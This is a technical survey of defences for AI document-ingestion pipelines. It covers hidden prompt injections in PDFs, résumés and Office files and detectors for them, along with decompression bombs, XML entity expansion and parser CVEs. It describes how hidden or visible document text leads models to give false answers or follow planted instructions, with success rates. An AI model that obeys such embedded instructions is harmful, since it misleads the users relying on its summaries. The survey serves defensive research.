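Zhang and colleagues built a more thorough filter, which hireEZ now uses. Its rules flag about 2% of résumés, based on the text's size, its contrast with the background and how much ink it leaves on the rendered page. A language model then reads only the flagged passages and classifies each one as an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident of formatting. The researchers estimate from manual checks that 86% of the filter's alarms were correct. The false alarms were mostly decorative text, watermark fragments and unusual headers.

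On web pages, filtering is cheap. Removing hidden elements added about 3% to the response time of Guo and Wei's retrieval systems.

### Scanners for suspicious structure

Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that looks for the structures behind their 25 PDF gaps, whether or not they hide anything. It checks for features such as replacement text, switched-off layers, ambiguous reading order and missing font information, and ignores the meaning of the text. It detected all 25 gaps.

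The 25 out of 25 score shows only that the rules work as intended, because Liu and Ming wrote each rule for a gap they already knew about and tested it on their own sample file for that gap. It doesn't measure how often the scanner would catch gaps outside the list, or files that use a listed gap in a different way. The scanner also flagged five of seven samples from someone else's collection of PDF attacks, though seven files are too few to settle much. The two it missed used metadata and zero-width characters, which it was never meant to cover.

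The evidence on false alarms is better because it comes from 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. The rules for overriding and hidden text each flagged less than 0.5% of the files in either collection. The font rules flagged 6.8% of the academic papers because LaTeX, the typesetting system many researchers use, often leaves out the table that links a font to its characters. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these files and found them all harmless. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look, not to block them. The conference committee that accepted the paper also raised the concern that the rules are rigid, so users can't tune them to trade missed attacks against false alarms.

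A trained detector can be tuned in this way, but it may learn to recognise traces of how researchers made the files instead of the hidden instructions in them. Thienpreecha and Subramanian designed the CrackedPDFs benchmark, published in July 2026, to expose detectors that do this. It contains 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 original documents. Hidden instructions appear in 9,774 of the PDFs, and the rest are harmless. Many of the harmless files are matched to a hostile file made from the same original, so that a detector can't score well from those traces alone.

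A simple model using only the extracted text got a perfect score, but an audit found that it relied partly on marker phrases the generator had put around the hidden instructions. The researchers removed those markers from the text they gave their main detector, which combines the text with features of the PDF's structure.

| Detector | F1 score on 2,919 test files |
|---|---|
| Main detector, using text and structure | 0.960 |
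| Best detector using structure only | 0.651 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.623 |
| PromptGuard, given extracted text | 0.390 |

The main detector missed 2 of the 973 hostile files and raised 78 false alarms on the 1,946 harmless ones, a rate of 4%. But a third of the test files were hostile. If 1% were, as with the hireEZ résumés, about four out of five alarms would be false at the same error rates.

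The weak result for structure alone suggests that the main detector may miss documents like Li's, which contain false facts and no instructions. It probably gets much of its accuracy from the wording of instructions, and a false payment term has no such wording. It also did badly on one kind of hidden message left out of training, ranking the hostile file above its harmless match only 42% of the time, slightly worse than chance. All the files were synthetic, one page long and made without any attempt to fool this detector. Thienpreecha and Subramanian say the results don't show robustness on real documents.

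### Comparing the text with a picture of the page

A more direct check is to render the page as an image, read the text in that image and compare it with the extracted text. This doesn't require a separate rule for each way of hiding text.

*PhantomLint* saves time by checking only passages that resemble one of a short list of phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. It renders the part of the page containing each match, runs OCR on the image and reports any words that are in the extracted text but not in the image. A document that discusses prompt injection in visible text therefore raises no alarm.

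PhantomLint found the hidden prompts in all 26 synthetic test files and in all 113 real documents that contained one. The second result is unsurprising, because the real documents came largely from web searches for well-known injection phrases, and PhantomLint has a list of such phrases. The false-alarm test, on 3,257 papers accepted by the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, is more informative. PhantomLint flagged three papers (0.09%), all because OCR had misread the page. It found no hidden prompts, although the conference's organisers had reported some in accepted papers. Authors may have removed them before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them. It would also miss a hidden claim that a company holds a security certificate, since that resembles nothing on its list.

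Zhang and colleagues gave a vision model the page images and complete extracted text of each résumé and asked it to find text that wasn't visible on the page. About 93% of its alarms were correct, compared with 86% for their rule-based filter. But the vision model found less of the hidden text. Based on the manual checks, it caught an estimated 77% of the résumés that either method correctly flagged, while the filter caught about 94%. When the vision model raised an alarm that the filter didn't, it was wrong slightly more than half the time, often because it labeled plainly visible text as hidden. About a quarter of the résumés dropped out of the comparison, mainly because the vision model timed out on long ones.

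Neither method's true miss rate is known. The researchers inspected 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both methods had passed and found no hidden text. Up to 3% of the passed résumés, or about 1,800, could still contain it, which is more than twice as many as the two methods found together.

### Reading the picture instead of the text

A service can also skip the comparison and give the model only the page image. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against the PDF gaps they describe, if the service does it for every page. Text found only in the extractor's output then never reaches the model.

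Gemini's web chat shows why the condition matters. It resisted every gap in files of 1, 40 and 80 pages, but at 120 pages every gap that overrides or hides text worked. The service probably switches to text extraction for long documents to save money, although Liu and Ming could observe only its answers. The user gets no sign that anything has changed, so someone who tested the service with a short contract could reasonably but wrongly trust it with a long one.

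### Rebuilding the page from the Office rules

Prism, Li's defence for Office files, renders the page only when necessary. The Office specification determines much of what a person sees, so a program can work that part out from the file.

Li writes the process as a chain of functions applied to a file *f*, starting from the innermost:

C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

The *atoms* step collects every piece of text from the relevant parts of the file, including headers and footnotes. *Visible* removes the pieces that the default view hides. *Display* applies the formats, so a stored 1,000,000 becomes $1,000 if Excel would show it that way. *Order* arranges the pieces, and *serialize* joins them into the text that the model receives.

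Some of these rules depend on context. White text is invisible on a white page but not on a blue one, so Prism checks the background before removing the text. A footer counts as visible only if the document's body refers to it. Prism can apply all of these rules in about 0.5 milliseconds per document.

The specification doesn't determine line breaks, overlapping objects or the exact position of a floating text box, which depend on the program that draws the page. Suppose a Word document contains the sentence "the contract is valid" and a floating box with the word "not". If the program places the box before "valid", the reader sees "the contract is not valid". For such cases Prism has a slower component, the render oracle, which draws the document with both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look. A vision model then transcribes both pictures. If the transcriptions agree on the order of the text,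 Prism uses that order. Otherwise it marks the passage as ambiguous.

Prism restored the correct reading in all five of Li's attack documents. Li then made 28 more with different values, wording and hiding places. For all 28, the extractor markitdown returned misleading text and Prism returned what a person sees. Three language models gave the false answer in all 84 trials with markitdown's text and in none of the 84 with Prism's.

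These attacks were new only in a limited sense, because they used the same four mechanisms as the original documents and the same researcher wrote both the attacks and the defence. Prism follows general display rules, so it should also handle other documents that use those features, but this is still a prediction. The fast component doesn't yet cover PowerPoint slide contents, or chart text and printed headers in Excel. The render oracle recovered the right order on all 14 test slides that had one clear reading order, including eight attacks.

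A developer can use Prism to replace the extractor or to check its output. Checking suits coding agents, which choose their own tools, but it is more lenient about reading order so that it doesn't flag ordinary slides. When used for checking, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), and several of those contained a real difference, such as text outside the visible slide.

### What the checks cost

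| Check | Average time per file | False alarms on harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| Prism, rules only | 0.0005 s | 2.6% |
| Liu and Ming's PDF scanner | under 0.3 s | 0.02% to 6.8%, depending on the rules and the collection |
| Zhang and colleagues' résumé filter | 1.35 s | about 0.2% (estimated) |
| Prism's render oracle | 12 s | not measured separately |
| Zhang and colleagues' vision comparison | 25 s | about 0.1% (estimated) |
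| *PhantomLint* | 68 s on academic papers | 0.09% |

The timings come from different files and computers, so only the large differences mean much. Every method that reads a picture takes at least ten seconds, and the others take less than two.

Li's estimate that reading page images costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting text rests on the same measurements. The render oracle took 12 seconds and markitdown took 63 milliseconds, a ratio of about 190 in time rather than price. The oracle draws each file twice, so a service that drew it once would take less time. The ratio can also change with the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, cite earlier work in which putting long passages into images reduced the number of tokens the model had to process. For the résumés, the vision comparison cost 134 times as much as the filter but only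 1.3 cents per file, which a company that reads a few hundred contracts a year could easily afford.

Prism's half-millisecond figure applies only to files that don't need the render oracle. In Li's sample of real documents, about 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word files contained a text box or drawing text, and 99% of presentations had several positioned pieces of text. At 12 seconds for each file that needs the oracle, the average works out to about 2.5 seconds for a Word file and nearly 12 for a presentation.

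### What counts as visible?

All these defences assume that a document has only one human view, but documents often have several. Li's definition leaves out speaker notes and the alternative text that describes pictures for blind readers. Deleting everything outside the default view would fail users who want the notes summarised and blind users who rely on the descriptions. It seems better to keep such text and label it, so the model can attribute a claim to the notes. Liu and Ming similarly argue that text extracted from a PDF doesn't always have to match the page, but that the service has to decide which differences are legitimate.

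Applications also display the same file differently. One of the two programs in Prism's render oracle misread the number format in Li's budget example, which is why Prism takes values from the specification and uses the pictures only for layout. Li acknowledges that both programs can make the same mistake, so their agreement is not proof. Neither program is Microsoft Office, which most recipients of a Word file will use to open it.

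Reading from images introduces its own errors. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, six models answering simple questions from page images scored between 93% and 102% of what they scored from text. When the answer required combining two passages, one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell to 62% of its text score, while four of the others lost little or nothing. Models have more trouble reading exact characters from images. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents all their tool outputs as images, and two of three models solved 9 to 10 percentage points fewer programming tasks. Misreading an account number or a dosage could do more harm than the attack the defence was meant to stop.

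Very small or very faint text is difficult to check because whether people can see it depends on the screen, the zoom and their eyesight. OCR sometimes reads text too faint for people to see, so *PhantomLint* blurs low-contrast areas before reading them. OCR can also fail to read text that people can make out with some effort. One of *PhantomLint*'s three false alarms was a passage deliberately set in very small type. Prism's rules don't settle whether people will see small text, because the specification describes the text's size, not whether anyone will notice it. Li found that some extremely small text got past the rules, but has not yet tested whether the render oracle would catch it.

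### Instructions in plain sight

A contract could state in ordinary type that any AI system reviewing it should describe its terms as standard. The file would pass every check described here, because the page and the extracted text agree. These checks establish that the model received what the page says, but not whether the model should obey it. When Guo and Wei combined removing hidden elements with their other defences, visible instructions in the body of the page made up 49% of the attacks that still worked. A check that uses a model to read the page is also vulnerable to visible instructions. Li notes that visible text might influence the vision model in Prism's render oracle, and leaves that risk to future work.

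Page images help somewhat, for a reason unrelated to visibility. Zhang and colleagues found that models are less likely to follow an instruction in an image than the same instruction in text, even when they can read both. They suggest this is because models learn to obey commands mostly from text during training, and they show that further training on harmless instructions in images makes the difference smaller. In one of their two benchmarks, with attacks adapted to the defence, the success rate fell from 100% to 17.8% against GPT-5.4 mini and from 98.2% to 10.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can send many documents may still succeed because only one has to work.

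The protection also varies by model and by what the instruction asks for. Liu and colleagues tested instructions to add a line to the answer, change its format or replace it. With page images, Qwen3-VL-8B added the line in 5% of cases but replaced its answer in 78%. Larger type and sharper images made the same model more likely to follow the instructions. This is a problem because a service needs sharp images to read the document accurately.

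Whether the model receives page images or OCR text also affects how often it follows instructions in a document. In one test, Qwen followed 71% of the instructions when it received the original text and 1% when it received page images. When the researchers ran OCR on those images and gave it the resulting text, it followed 42%, despite the recognition errors. An OCR pipeline can therefore give the model text that matches the page and still lose most of the protection that images would have provided.

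## How can a small file exhaust the ingestion system?

Some files prevent the extractor from finishing, so nobody can check the extracted text. The best known are decompression bombs, small compressed files that expand to a size the system cannot handle. Other files keep a parser running forever or make it build an enormous list in memory. The service may stop working for everyone who uses it, though the attacker learns no secrets this way.

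### How a few kilobytes become gigabytes

Compression replaces repetition with short instructions, so a file that repeats one character a million times shrinks to about a kilobyte. Most ZIP archives use DEFLATE, which can expand data by a factor of at most 1,032, according to *A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019). A 1 MB archive can therefore expand to about 1 GB, which many servers could handle.

Packing archives inside archives multiplies their expansion factors, which can reach about a million with two layers and a billion with three. Most unzip programs open only the outer layer, so nesting doesn't put them at risk. Ingestion pipelines often open the inner layers too, because the document the user wants may be inside. Apache Tika, for example, passes each unpacked file to another parser.

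Fifield found a way past the factor of 1,032 without nesting. Many parsers allow several entries in an archive's central directory to refer to the same data. Suppose 1,000 bytes of compressed data expand to 1 MB. With one entry, the archive is 1,078 bytes and expands by a factor of 928. Each further entry adds only 47 bytes, so an archive with 1,000 entries is about 48,000 bytes. A program that unpacks them all writes the same megabyte 1,000 times, or 1 GB in total, which is about 20,800 times the archive's size. Doubling the archive's size makes room for twice the data and twice the references, which roughly quadruples the output.

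Some parsers reject this simple version, so Fifield published a more compatible one. The table compares two of those archives with 42.zip, an older bomb with six layers.

| Archive | Size | After unpacking one layer | After unpacking every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.zip | 42 kB | 0.6 MB | 4.5 million GB |
| Fifield's small archive | 42 kB | 5.5 GB | 5.5 GB |
| Fifield's large archive | 10 MB | 281,000 GB | 281,000 GB |

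Python's ZIP module unpacked archives of this kind for more than four years after the paper came out (CVE-2024-0450). The fix, announced in *Quoted zip-bomb protection for zipfile* (Durbin, 2024), makes the module reject any archive with overlapping entries.

XML can expand without any compression. An XML document can define entities, which are abbreviations that the parser replaces with longer text, and one entity can contain others. If each entity stands for ten copies of the next, nine such steps turn one abbreviation into a billion copies of the last piece of text. The file itself may be under a kilobyte. A limit on the archive's unpacked size won't catch this, because the expansion happens later, in the XML parser.

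PDFs can contain a similar structure. A page can reuse a stored drawing, such as a logo, and that drawing can include others. vuln.today's *Pypdf*, a list of flaws in the PDF library pypdf, describes how the library revisited a drawing at every reference to it. If each drawing includes the next one twice, 30 levels lead to more than a billion visits. pypdf's existing check for drawings that include themselves didn't catch this, because none of these drawings do. Version 6.16.1 fixed the flaw in September 2026.

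### Parsers that never finish

Python's module for tar archives had a flaw (CVE-2025-8194) that could make it run forever. An archive could send the module back to a part it had already read, so it read the same entries repeatedly. OSV's *Tarfile infinite loop during parsing with negative member offset*, an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives it a severity of 7.5. Listing the archive's contents was enough to trigger the loop, so a program that checked the contents before unpacking would also have hung. Python's developers have patched the flaw, and MITRE's *Tarfile infinite loop during parsing with negative member offset* recorded no known exploitation in July 2025.

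pypdf had an endless loop that a file could trigger during ordinary text extraction, which is the main thing a pipeline uses the library for. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59936* (2026) gives a severity of 8.7 and says that version 6.14.1 fixes the flaw.

By late October 2026, vuln.today listed 54 CVEs for pypdf, 47 of them from that year. Nearly all involve excessive processing time or memory use. A high count partly reflects how closely people have examined a library, so it doesn't show that pypdf is worse than an extractor with three CVEs.

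It's more revealing that several of the fixes repaired or extended earlier ones:

- pypdf limited the output of one compression method to 75 MB, but a less common method could still use 1 GB for each block of data. Version 6.4.0 gave both the same limit, according to OSV's *pypdf's LZWDecode streams be manipulated to exhaust RAM* (2026).
- A PDF could state a huge length for a block that held little data, and pypdf used memory to match. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31826* (2026) links to the fix in version 6.8.0. Three months later, GitLab's *GHSA-jm82-fx9c-mx94* (2026) reported that pypdf sometimes ignored its limit on stated lengths if the file gave no length at all. Version 6.13.3 fixed that.
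- pypdf could spend a very long time rebuilding a damaged file's index. A first fix saved some of the work between attempts, but the library still reloaded the entire file each time, until version 6.21.2.

LangSec would predict trouble with damaged files, because a parser that repairs bad input does extra work that the sender controls. Two other flaws affected only pypdf's lenient mode, which tries to read malformed files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22691* (2026) describes a flaw that caused long runtimes and was fixed in version 6.6.0, and OSV's *pypdf* (2026) describes one that caused an endless loop and was fixed in version 6.9.2.

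In version 6.21.0, the developers added a budget for the total work of parsing a file. This seems more promising than another limit on a single feature, since it can also stop expansions nobody has thought of yet.

### The limit that Docling checked too late

The extractor Docling can read METS-GBS archives, which are compressed packages of digitised books. Probably few developers who use Docling have heard of the format. But Docling has to look inside certain incoming archives to check whether they are METS-GBS, so a sender can trigger the code that does this check.

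In May 2026, OSV's *Docling's METS GBS backend is vulnerable to XML Entity Expansion (XXE) attacks* (2026) reported that the backend expanded nested XML entities without a limit (CVE-2026-31248). Mend.io's *CVE-2026-31248* (2026) lists version 2.91.0 as the fix.

A broader advisory followed in June. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44018* (2026), versions from 2.45.0 and before 2.91.0 had no protection against decompression bombs when reading these archives or detecting their format. The same flaw let external XML entities expose local files. Version 2.91.0 fixed it, and OSV's *Docling* (2026) lists the new limits for each archive: 300 MB of unpacked data in total, 10 MB per file, and 1,000 files or folders. Docling was to keep a running total and stop as soon as an archive exceeded a limit.

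Both flaws can make the service unavailable, but CVE-2026-31248 scored 7.5 for severity and CVE-2026-44018 only 5.5. The lower score is based on a user on the machine opening the file, which doesn't fit an automatic pipeline.

Docling's limit of 1,000 members per tar archive didn't work because Docling checked it too late. According to a later advisory in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Docling package*, Docling asked Python's tar module for the complete list of members, which the module builds in memory, and only then compared the count with the limit. A small archive with a very large number of empty members could therefore exhaust the memory before the check. The size limits couldn't help, since empty members add nothing to the total. GitLab's summary doesn't name a version that fixes this.

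Docling's code checked the number of members only after the tar module had processed the entire archive. A reviewer could easily have mistaken this for checking input before processing it, because the check came before the code used the members. Shotgun parsing, in which checks are scattered through the code, often fails this way. A program that read one member at a time and stopped at number 1,001 would have needed almost no memory.

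The case also complicates LangSec's rule that a program should fully recognise its input before processing it. The sender can increase the work that recognition takes, so a recogniser needs its own limits and has to reject a file as soon as it exceeds one. A precise grammar doesn't replace those limits. Fifield tested the bombs on a ZIP parser generated from a formal grammar, and it unpacked the two archives in the table, as most of the other parsers did.

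### Which limits work, and where

No single limit stops every kind of exhaustion. The settings in this table come from the Docling advisory, from Larson for PyPI, and from Apache Tika's *Setting Limits*.

| Limit | What it stops | What can get past it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | bombs of any design, if the program counts what they produce | endless loops without output; long lists of empty members | 300 MB in Docling |
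| Ratio of output to input | small files that expand enormously | large files that expand moderately | 50 on PyPI, 100 in Tika |
| Depth | archives in archives; deeply nested XML | overlapping entries in one archive | 10 layers of archives in Tika |
| Number of entries | very long member lists | one huge file | 1,000 in Docling |
| Time | endless loops and slow parsing | a file that fills the memory within seconds | 1 hour in Tika |
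| Memory | anything that fills the memory | loops that use only the processor | set on the process that runs the parser |

A system that limits compression ratio also needs a limit on total output. A 200 MB archive with a ratio of 49 passes PyPI's ratio limit but unpacks to nearly 10 GB.

The program has to measure these quantities while it reads. Adding up the sizes stated in the archive takes less computation but is unreliable, because the attacker writes those numbers. Fifield also advises against a separate filter in front of the parser, since two ZIP parsers may produce different lists of files from the same archive. The check for overlapping entries therefore belongs inside the parser that unpacks the archive. Fifield would still put that parser in a sandbox with limits on time, memory and disk space.

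Limits also have to cover the whole file, including everything embedded in it. If each layer got its own limit, adding layers would raise the total limit. In Tika, a PDF inside a ZIP archive inside an e-mail shares the e-mail's one-hour time limit. But Tika sets no default limit on the amount of extracted text or the number of embedded documents, so developers have to choose their own.

Time limits only help if something can stop the parser. Apache Tika can kill a hung parser that runs in a separate process, but not one that runs inside the application. Böck (2019), in *clamav*, described a similar problem with the virus scanner ClamAV. It took extremely long to scan Fifield's archives, and if someone interrupted a scan, the shared background process kept using the processor. ClamAV's developers have since added a limit on scanning time.

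### Ordinary files that exceed the limits

Strict limits also block legitimate files. Larson explains that PyPI allows a compression ratio as high as 50 because some packages contain a lot of data that compresses well. pypdf's *Security* documentation includes instructions for raising the 75 MB limit if developers' files need more. Docling's limit of 1,000 members could be a problem for its intended use, since a 400-page book with three files per page would have 1,200.

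Slow files are hard to tell from hostile ones. Apache Tika gives the example of a mailbox conversion that legitimately takes ten minutes. To handle such cases, Tika sets one time limit of an hour for the whole task and another of two minutes without any sign of progress. The conversion can continue because it keeps reporting progress, while Tika can stop a hung parser two minutes after its last report.

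A program's behavior at the limit matters as much as the limit's value. It can reject the file or return the part it has already processed. A partial result is dangerous if nobody knows it's partial. When Tika reaches its limit for unpacking embedded files, it keeps what it has and reports success, with only a warning in a log. When it reaches its limit for extracted text, it sets a marker that the application can check.

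GoodMem, a service that stores documents for AI applications, can make pictures of spreadsheets. According to its *OOXML Processing Limits* documentation, if a sheet is too large, the picture shows only the top left part, and developers can't tell from the interface whether it shows the whole sheet. GoodMem advises treating pictures of large sheets as previews.

A resource limit can therefore cause an extraction divergence. A sender could presumably pad a contract so that the extractor stops before an unwelcome clause. Someone scrolling through the file in Word would still find the clause, but the model would never receive it. For contracts that exceed the limit, rejecting the file with a clear error seems better than passing on partial text. A search index can keep the partial text if it labels that text as incomplete.

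### What exhaustion costs an AI service

Larson doesn't consider exhaustion a major concern for package installers, where the worst result is one failed installation or one unusable computer. It matters more for package repositories, where an outage affects everyone. An ingestion service with a shared queue is more like a repository. If a file keeps a Tika process busy for the full hour without the process going silent, an attacker who sends one such file every hour can occupy that process all day. Per-customer quotas would keep one account from taking all the capacity.

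The advisories describe harm to the computer that parses the file. The effects on agents and models are inferred from how these systems work.

Agents may make the problem worse by retrying. If a converter fails, a coding agent may write its own script with a different library, which may lack the limit that stopped the first attempt. A queue can also cause repeated failures, even without a model, if it treats a crash as temporary and gives the same file to the next worker. A pipeline could record that a file has exceeded a limit and block every later attempt to process it, whichever tool the agent chooses.

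Text that is harmless to the host can still take a lot of computation for models to process. Docling's limit for a whole archive is 300 MB. At about four characters per token, that much plain text would contain 75 million tokens, or 75,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each. A retrieval system has to compute an embedding for every passage. In a design like ESOFinder's, where a language model also writes a description of each passage, one upload would lead to 75,000 model calls before any user asked a question.

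A limit on tokens per document would prevent this, and it can be much lower than the limit that protects the host's memory. Text from a decompression bomb tends to be repetitive, so a pipeline could avoid most of the embedding work by skipping passages identical to ones it has already indexed. Skipping duplicates wouldn't help against a file of varied text, which compresses less but takes just as much work to embed.

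## How can a document read files, write files or run code on the host?

A parser has the permissions of the account that runs it. The parser may only need to read one document and output text, but the account can usually read and write other files, contact other computers and run programs. A hostile document can make the parser use those permissions in ways the developer did not intend.

### Documents that refer to other files

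An XML entity is an abbreviation that a parser replaces with longer text. An external entity gives a file location or web address for that text, and a parser that supports the feature fetches the content and inserts it. Organisations can use this to share text among their own documents. But when a server parses a stranger's document, the parser uses the server's access to fetch whatever file or address the stranger specified.

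Apache Tika's PDF parser had this flaw, which Paras Jain and Yakov Shafranovich of Amazon reported. A PDF can contain a form written in an XML format called XFA, and Tika followed external entities in these forms. Allison (2025) warned in *CVE-2025-54988* that an attacker might read sensitive data or make the server send requests to internal systems or other organisations' servers. Making a server send such requests is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), and it can let an attacker send requests to internal systems they can't reach directly.

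The attacker needed only a pipeline that parsed PDFs with Tika 1.13 to 3.2.1. The announcement mentions no optional feature that had to be enabled, and several Tika packages include the PDF parser, so developers could have installed it without realizing. Version 3.2.2 fixed the flaw in August 2025. In December, Apache published a second identifier, CVE-2025-66516, because the first announcement had named only the PDF module but the fix was in Tika's core module. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), anyone who had updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable.

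### File names that lead out of the folder

Each item in an e-mail or archive has a name, and a program that saves the items may simply add that name to the path of the destination folder. In a path traversal attack, the name includes steps up to a parent folder, which can make the program save the item elsewhere on the disk.

The unstructured library had a flaw in the function that reads MSG files, Outlook's format for saved messages. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) describes how a message with a malicious attachment could make the library write or overwrite files anywhere on the disk, presumably within the process's permissions. The flaw affected every version before 0.18.18, which fixed it.

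The advisory gives no other conditions. Pipelines that left attachment processing off were probably safe, but leaving it off is not a substitute for upgrading.

Writing a file can be enough to run code. If an attacker replaces part of a Python program, the new code runs when the program next starts. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2143* (2026) lists this as one consequence of a similar flaw in Docling, along with altered start-up scripts and changed remote-login keys. The unchecked names were in ZIP archives of models for EasyOCR, a text-recognition program. An attacker had to take over the download source, so sending a document would not have worked. Docling fixed the flaw in version 2.91.0.

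A file name can also come from a web server. docling-core, the library that defines Docling's document format, could unsafely use the name a server suggested for a downloaded file. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Docling-Core package* (2026), the risk is limited to applications that accept web addresses from people they don't trust. Version 2.74.1 fixed the flaw.

### Data files that contain code

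Programs often save data structures to disk and load them later. Loading them is called deserialisation, and in some formats it can run code. Python's pickle format is the best-known example. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Developers should therefore load a pickle file only if they would be willing to run a program from the same source.

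The PDF library pdfminer.six uses tables to convert a font's character codes into characters, and it came with a folder of these tables saved as pickle files. A PDF specifies the table it uses. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-64512 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a malicious PDF could specify a file in a different folder. If that file was a malicious pickle, its code ran when the library processed the PDF. Version 20251107 fixed this in November 2025.

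The PDF only points to the pickle file, so the attacker also needs such a file somewhere the process can read. NVD's description doesn't state this explicitly, so someone skimming it could conclude that one PDF is always enough. Whether an outsider can get such a file there depends on what else the host accepts and stores.

The first fix was incomplete. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-70559* (2026) records that pdfminer.six still loaded these tables with pickle, without validating them. Someone who could put a malicious file where the application would load it could run code or gain the permissions of a more trusted process. Version 20251230 fixed this second flaw. Judging by the two descriptions, the first fix dealt with where the file came from but kept the dangerous format. The tables contain only character codes, so a data-only format would have been enough.

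These flaws reached well beyond people who had chosen pdfminer.six, since other tools such as unstructured call it.

The conditions needed to exploit a flaw in Docling are disputed. PyYAML, a common Python library for reading YAML, a text format for settings and data, can build arbitrary Python objects if a program calls it in an unsafe mode. Researchers at the security company Oligo found that docling-core called PyYAML in this mode (CVE-2026-24009). Lumelsky (2026), in *Docling RCE*, wrote that an attacker could run code "simply by supplying a malicious document" during normal parsing.

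OSV's *CVE-2026-24009* (2026) gives much narrower conditions. The application had to use PyYAML older than 5.4 and pass untrusted YAML to the function that loads a saved Docling document. Version 2.48.4 of docling-core fixed the flaw, and updating PyYAML also removes the danger.

The advisory is the better guide, because an ordinary pipeline that receives PDFs and Word files has no reason to call that function. Lumelsky's description therefore fits only applications that accept saved Docling documents from strangers. Oligo also sells a product that detects this kind of attack. But Lumelsky is right that many developers depend on PyYAML without having heard of it, because another library installed it. They would have had trouble finding out whether they met the first condition.

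### Documents that contain programs

Some document formats are programming languages. One is TeX, the typesetting system underneath LaTeX, so typesetting a stranger's TeX file means running a program that the stranger wrote. TeX has commands for opening and writing files, which authors use for things like tables of contents.

Docling can convert LaTeX files, and version 2.94.0 added the option of using Tectonic, a program that runs TeX, to draw diagrams written in the TeX-based language TikZ. Docling didn't restrict TeX's file commands, so a hostile document could read any file the converter could read and write any file it could write. If the developer had also turned on a separate option, the document could run shell commands. *Docling*, cve.yack.one's list of the software's CVEs, gives the flaw a severity of 8.8. Default installations were safe because developers had to select Tectonic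 themselves, and version 2.132.0 fixed the flaw. Using a general-purpose programming language just to draw a diagram resembles the mistakes that Momot and colleagues describe.

Web pages raise the same problem because they can contain JavaScript. Docling can optionally display an HTML file in a real browser, which it controls through Playwright. From version 2.82.0 until 2.91.0, the browser ran the page's scripts and let them contact any address on the network, including internal services. Another flaw remained after that was fixed, and until version 2.118.1 a page could make the browser include a text file from the host in the picture it produced. This worked only if the application gave Docling the page as a file on disk, and it didn't affect Docling's command-line program or server.

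Both flaws are awkward for anyone who displays pages in a real browser to defend a model against hidden text.

An EPS image is a program written in PostScript, a language for describing pages, and the most widely used PostScript interpreter is Ghostscript. Pillow, Python's most popular image library, relies on Ghostscript to draw EPS images. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reports that Pillow 13.0.0, released in October, fixed flaws in its handling of EPS, JPEG and TIFF images. Some of these flaws let a crafted image run commands through Ghostscript.

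Ghostscript has a sandbox to limit what a PostScript program can do. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) reported that researchers had escaped it with crafted files and run commands on servers through common applications that process uploads (CVE-2026-125396). An ingestion pipeline that converts images with Ghostscript does much the same work as those applications. The article's summary doesn't name a fixed version, so operators would need to check with Ghostscript's developers.

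### Decoders that write outside their memory

Image and video decoders are usually written for speed in C or C++, languages that let a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved. If a decoder reserves too little memory for a picture, a malicious file can overwrite whatever is stored next to that memory. An attacker with enough control over what gets overwritten can run code. An extractor written in Python avoids this problem in its own code but often calls libraries that don't.

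vLLM, a popular program for running language models on a server, decodes images and video before passing them to models that accept them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how an attacker can run commands on the server by sending it a link to a malicious video. The attack exploits a memory error in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format also used in video. vLLM used this decoder through the libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg.

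An attacker who overwrites memory normally has to guess where a program's data is, because operating systems put it at unpredictable addresses. But vLLM also revealed a memory address in the error message it returned for an invalid image. According to NVD, this cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

The flaw affected only vLLM servers running a video model, from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it. A default installation of vLLM requires no password. Setting an API key didn't prevent the attack, because one route into the server processed the attacker's data before checking the key. Red Hat, which sells several products that include vLLM, added three more security notices to NVD's record in late June 2026, nearly five months after the flaw became public.

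The vLLM attack used a video rather than a document, and the decoder was in the model server rather than an extractor, but the attack is still relevant to document agents. Giving a model page images prevents most of the false text that PDFs can produce, but some program has to decode those images. If the model server does this, a memory error there may expose the requests of all the server's users.

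### Docling's 2026 advisories

Docling's many advisories give a better idea than single cases of how often each cause occurs. GitLab lists 14 for 2026, and cve.yack.one lists 16 for the main package. The lists overlap and together cover 18 flaws, which the table sorts by main cause.

| Main cause | Flaws | Work with ordinary settings | Need an optional feature | Don't involve a hostile document |
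|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following references to files or web addresses | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Resource exhaustion | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedded programming languages | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ignoring the developer's own settings | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unchecked file names | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Nine of the 18 Docling flaws worked with ordinary settings, but none of those nine let a document write a file or run code. They exhausted the host's resources or exposed local files, and the flaw in Docling's handling of digitised books did both. Writing files required the optional TeX engine, and running code required either that engine or the optional browser. The total of 18 therefore overstates the danger to someone who installed Docling and changed nothing.

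The two flaws in the fourth row are different because they bypassed the developer's settings. One loaded installed third-party plug-ins that the developer had barred. The other sent page images to a remote text-recognition service even though the developer had switched remote services off. Version 2.131.0 fixed both.

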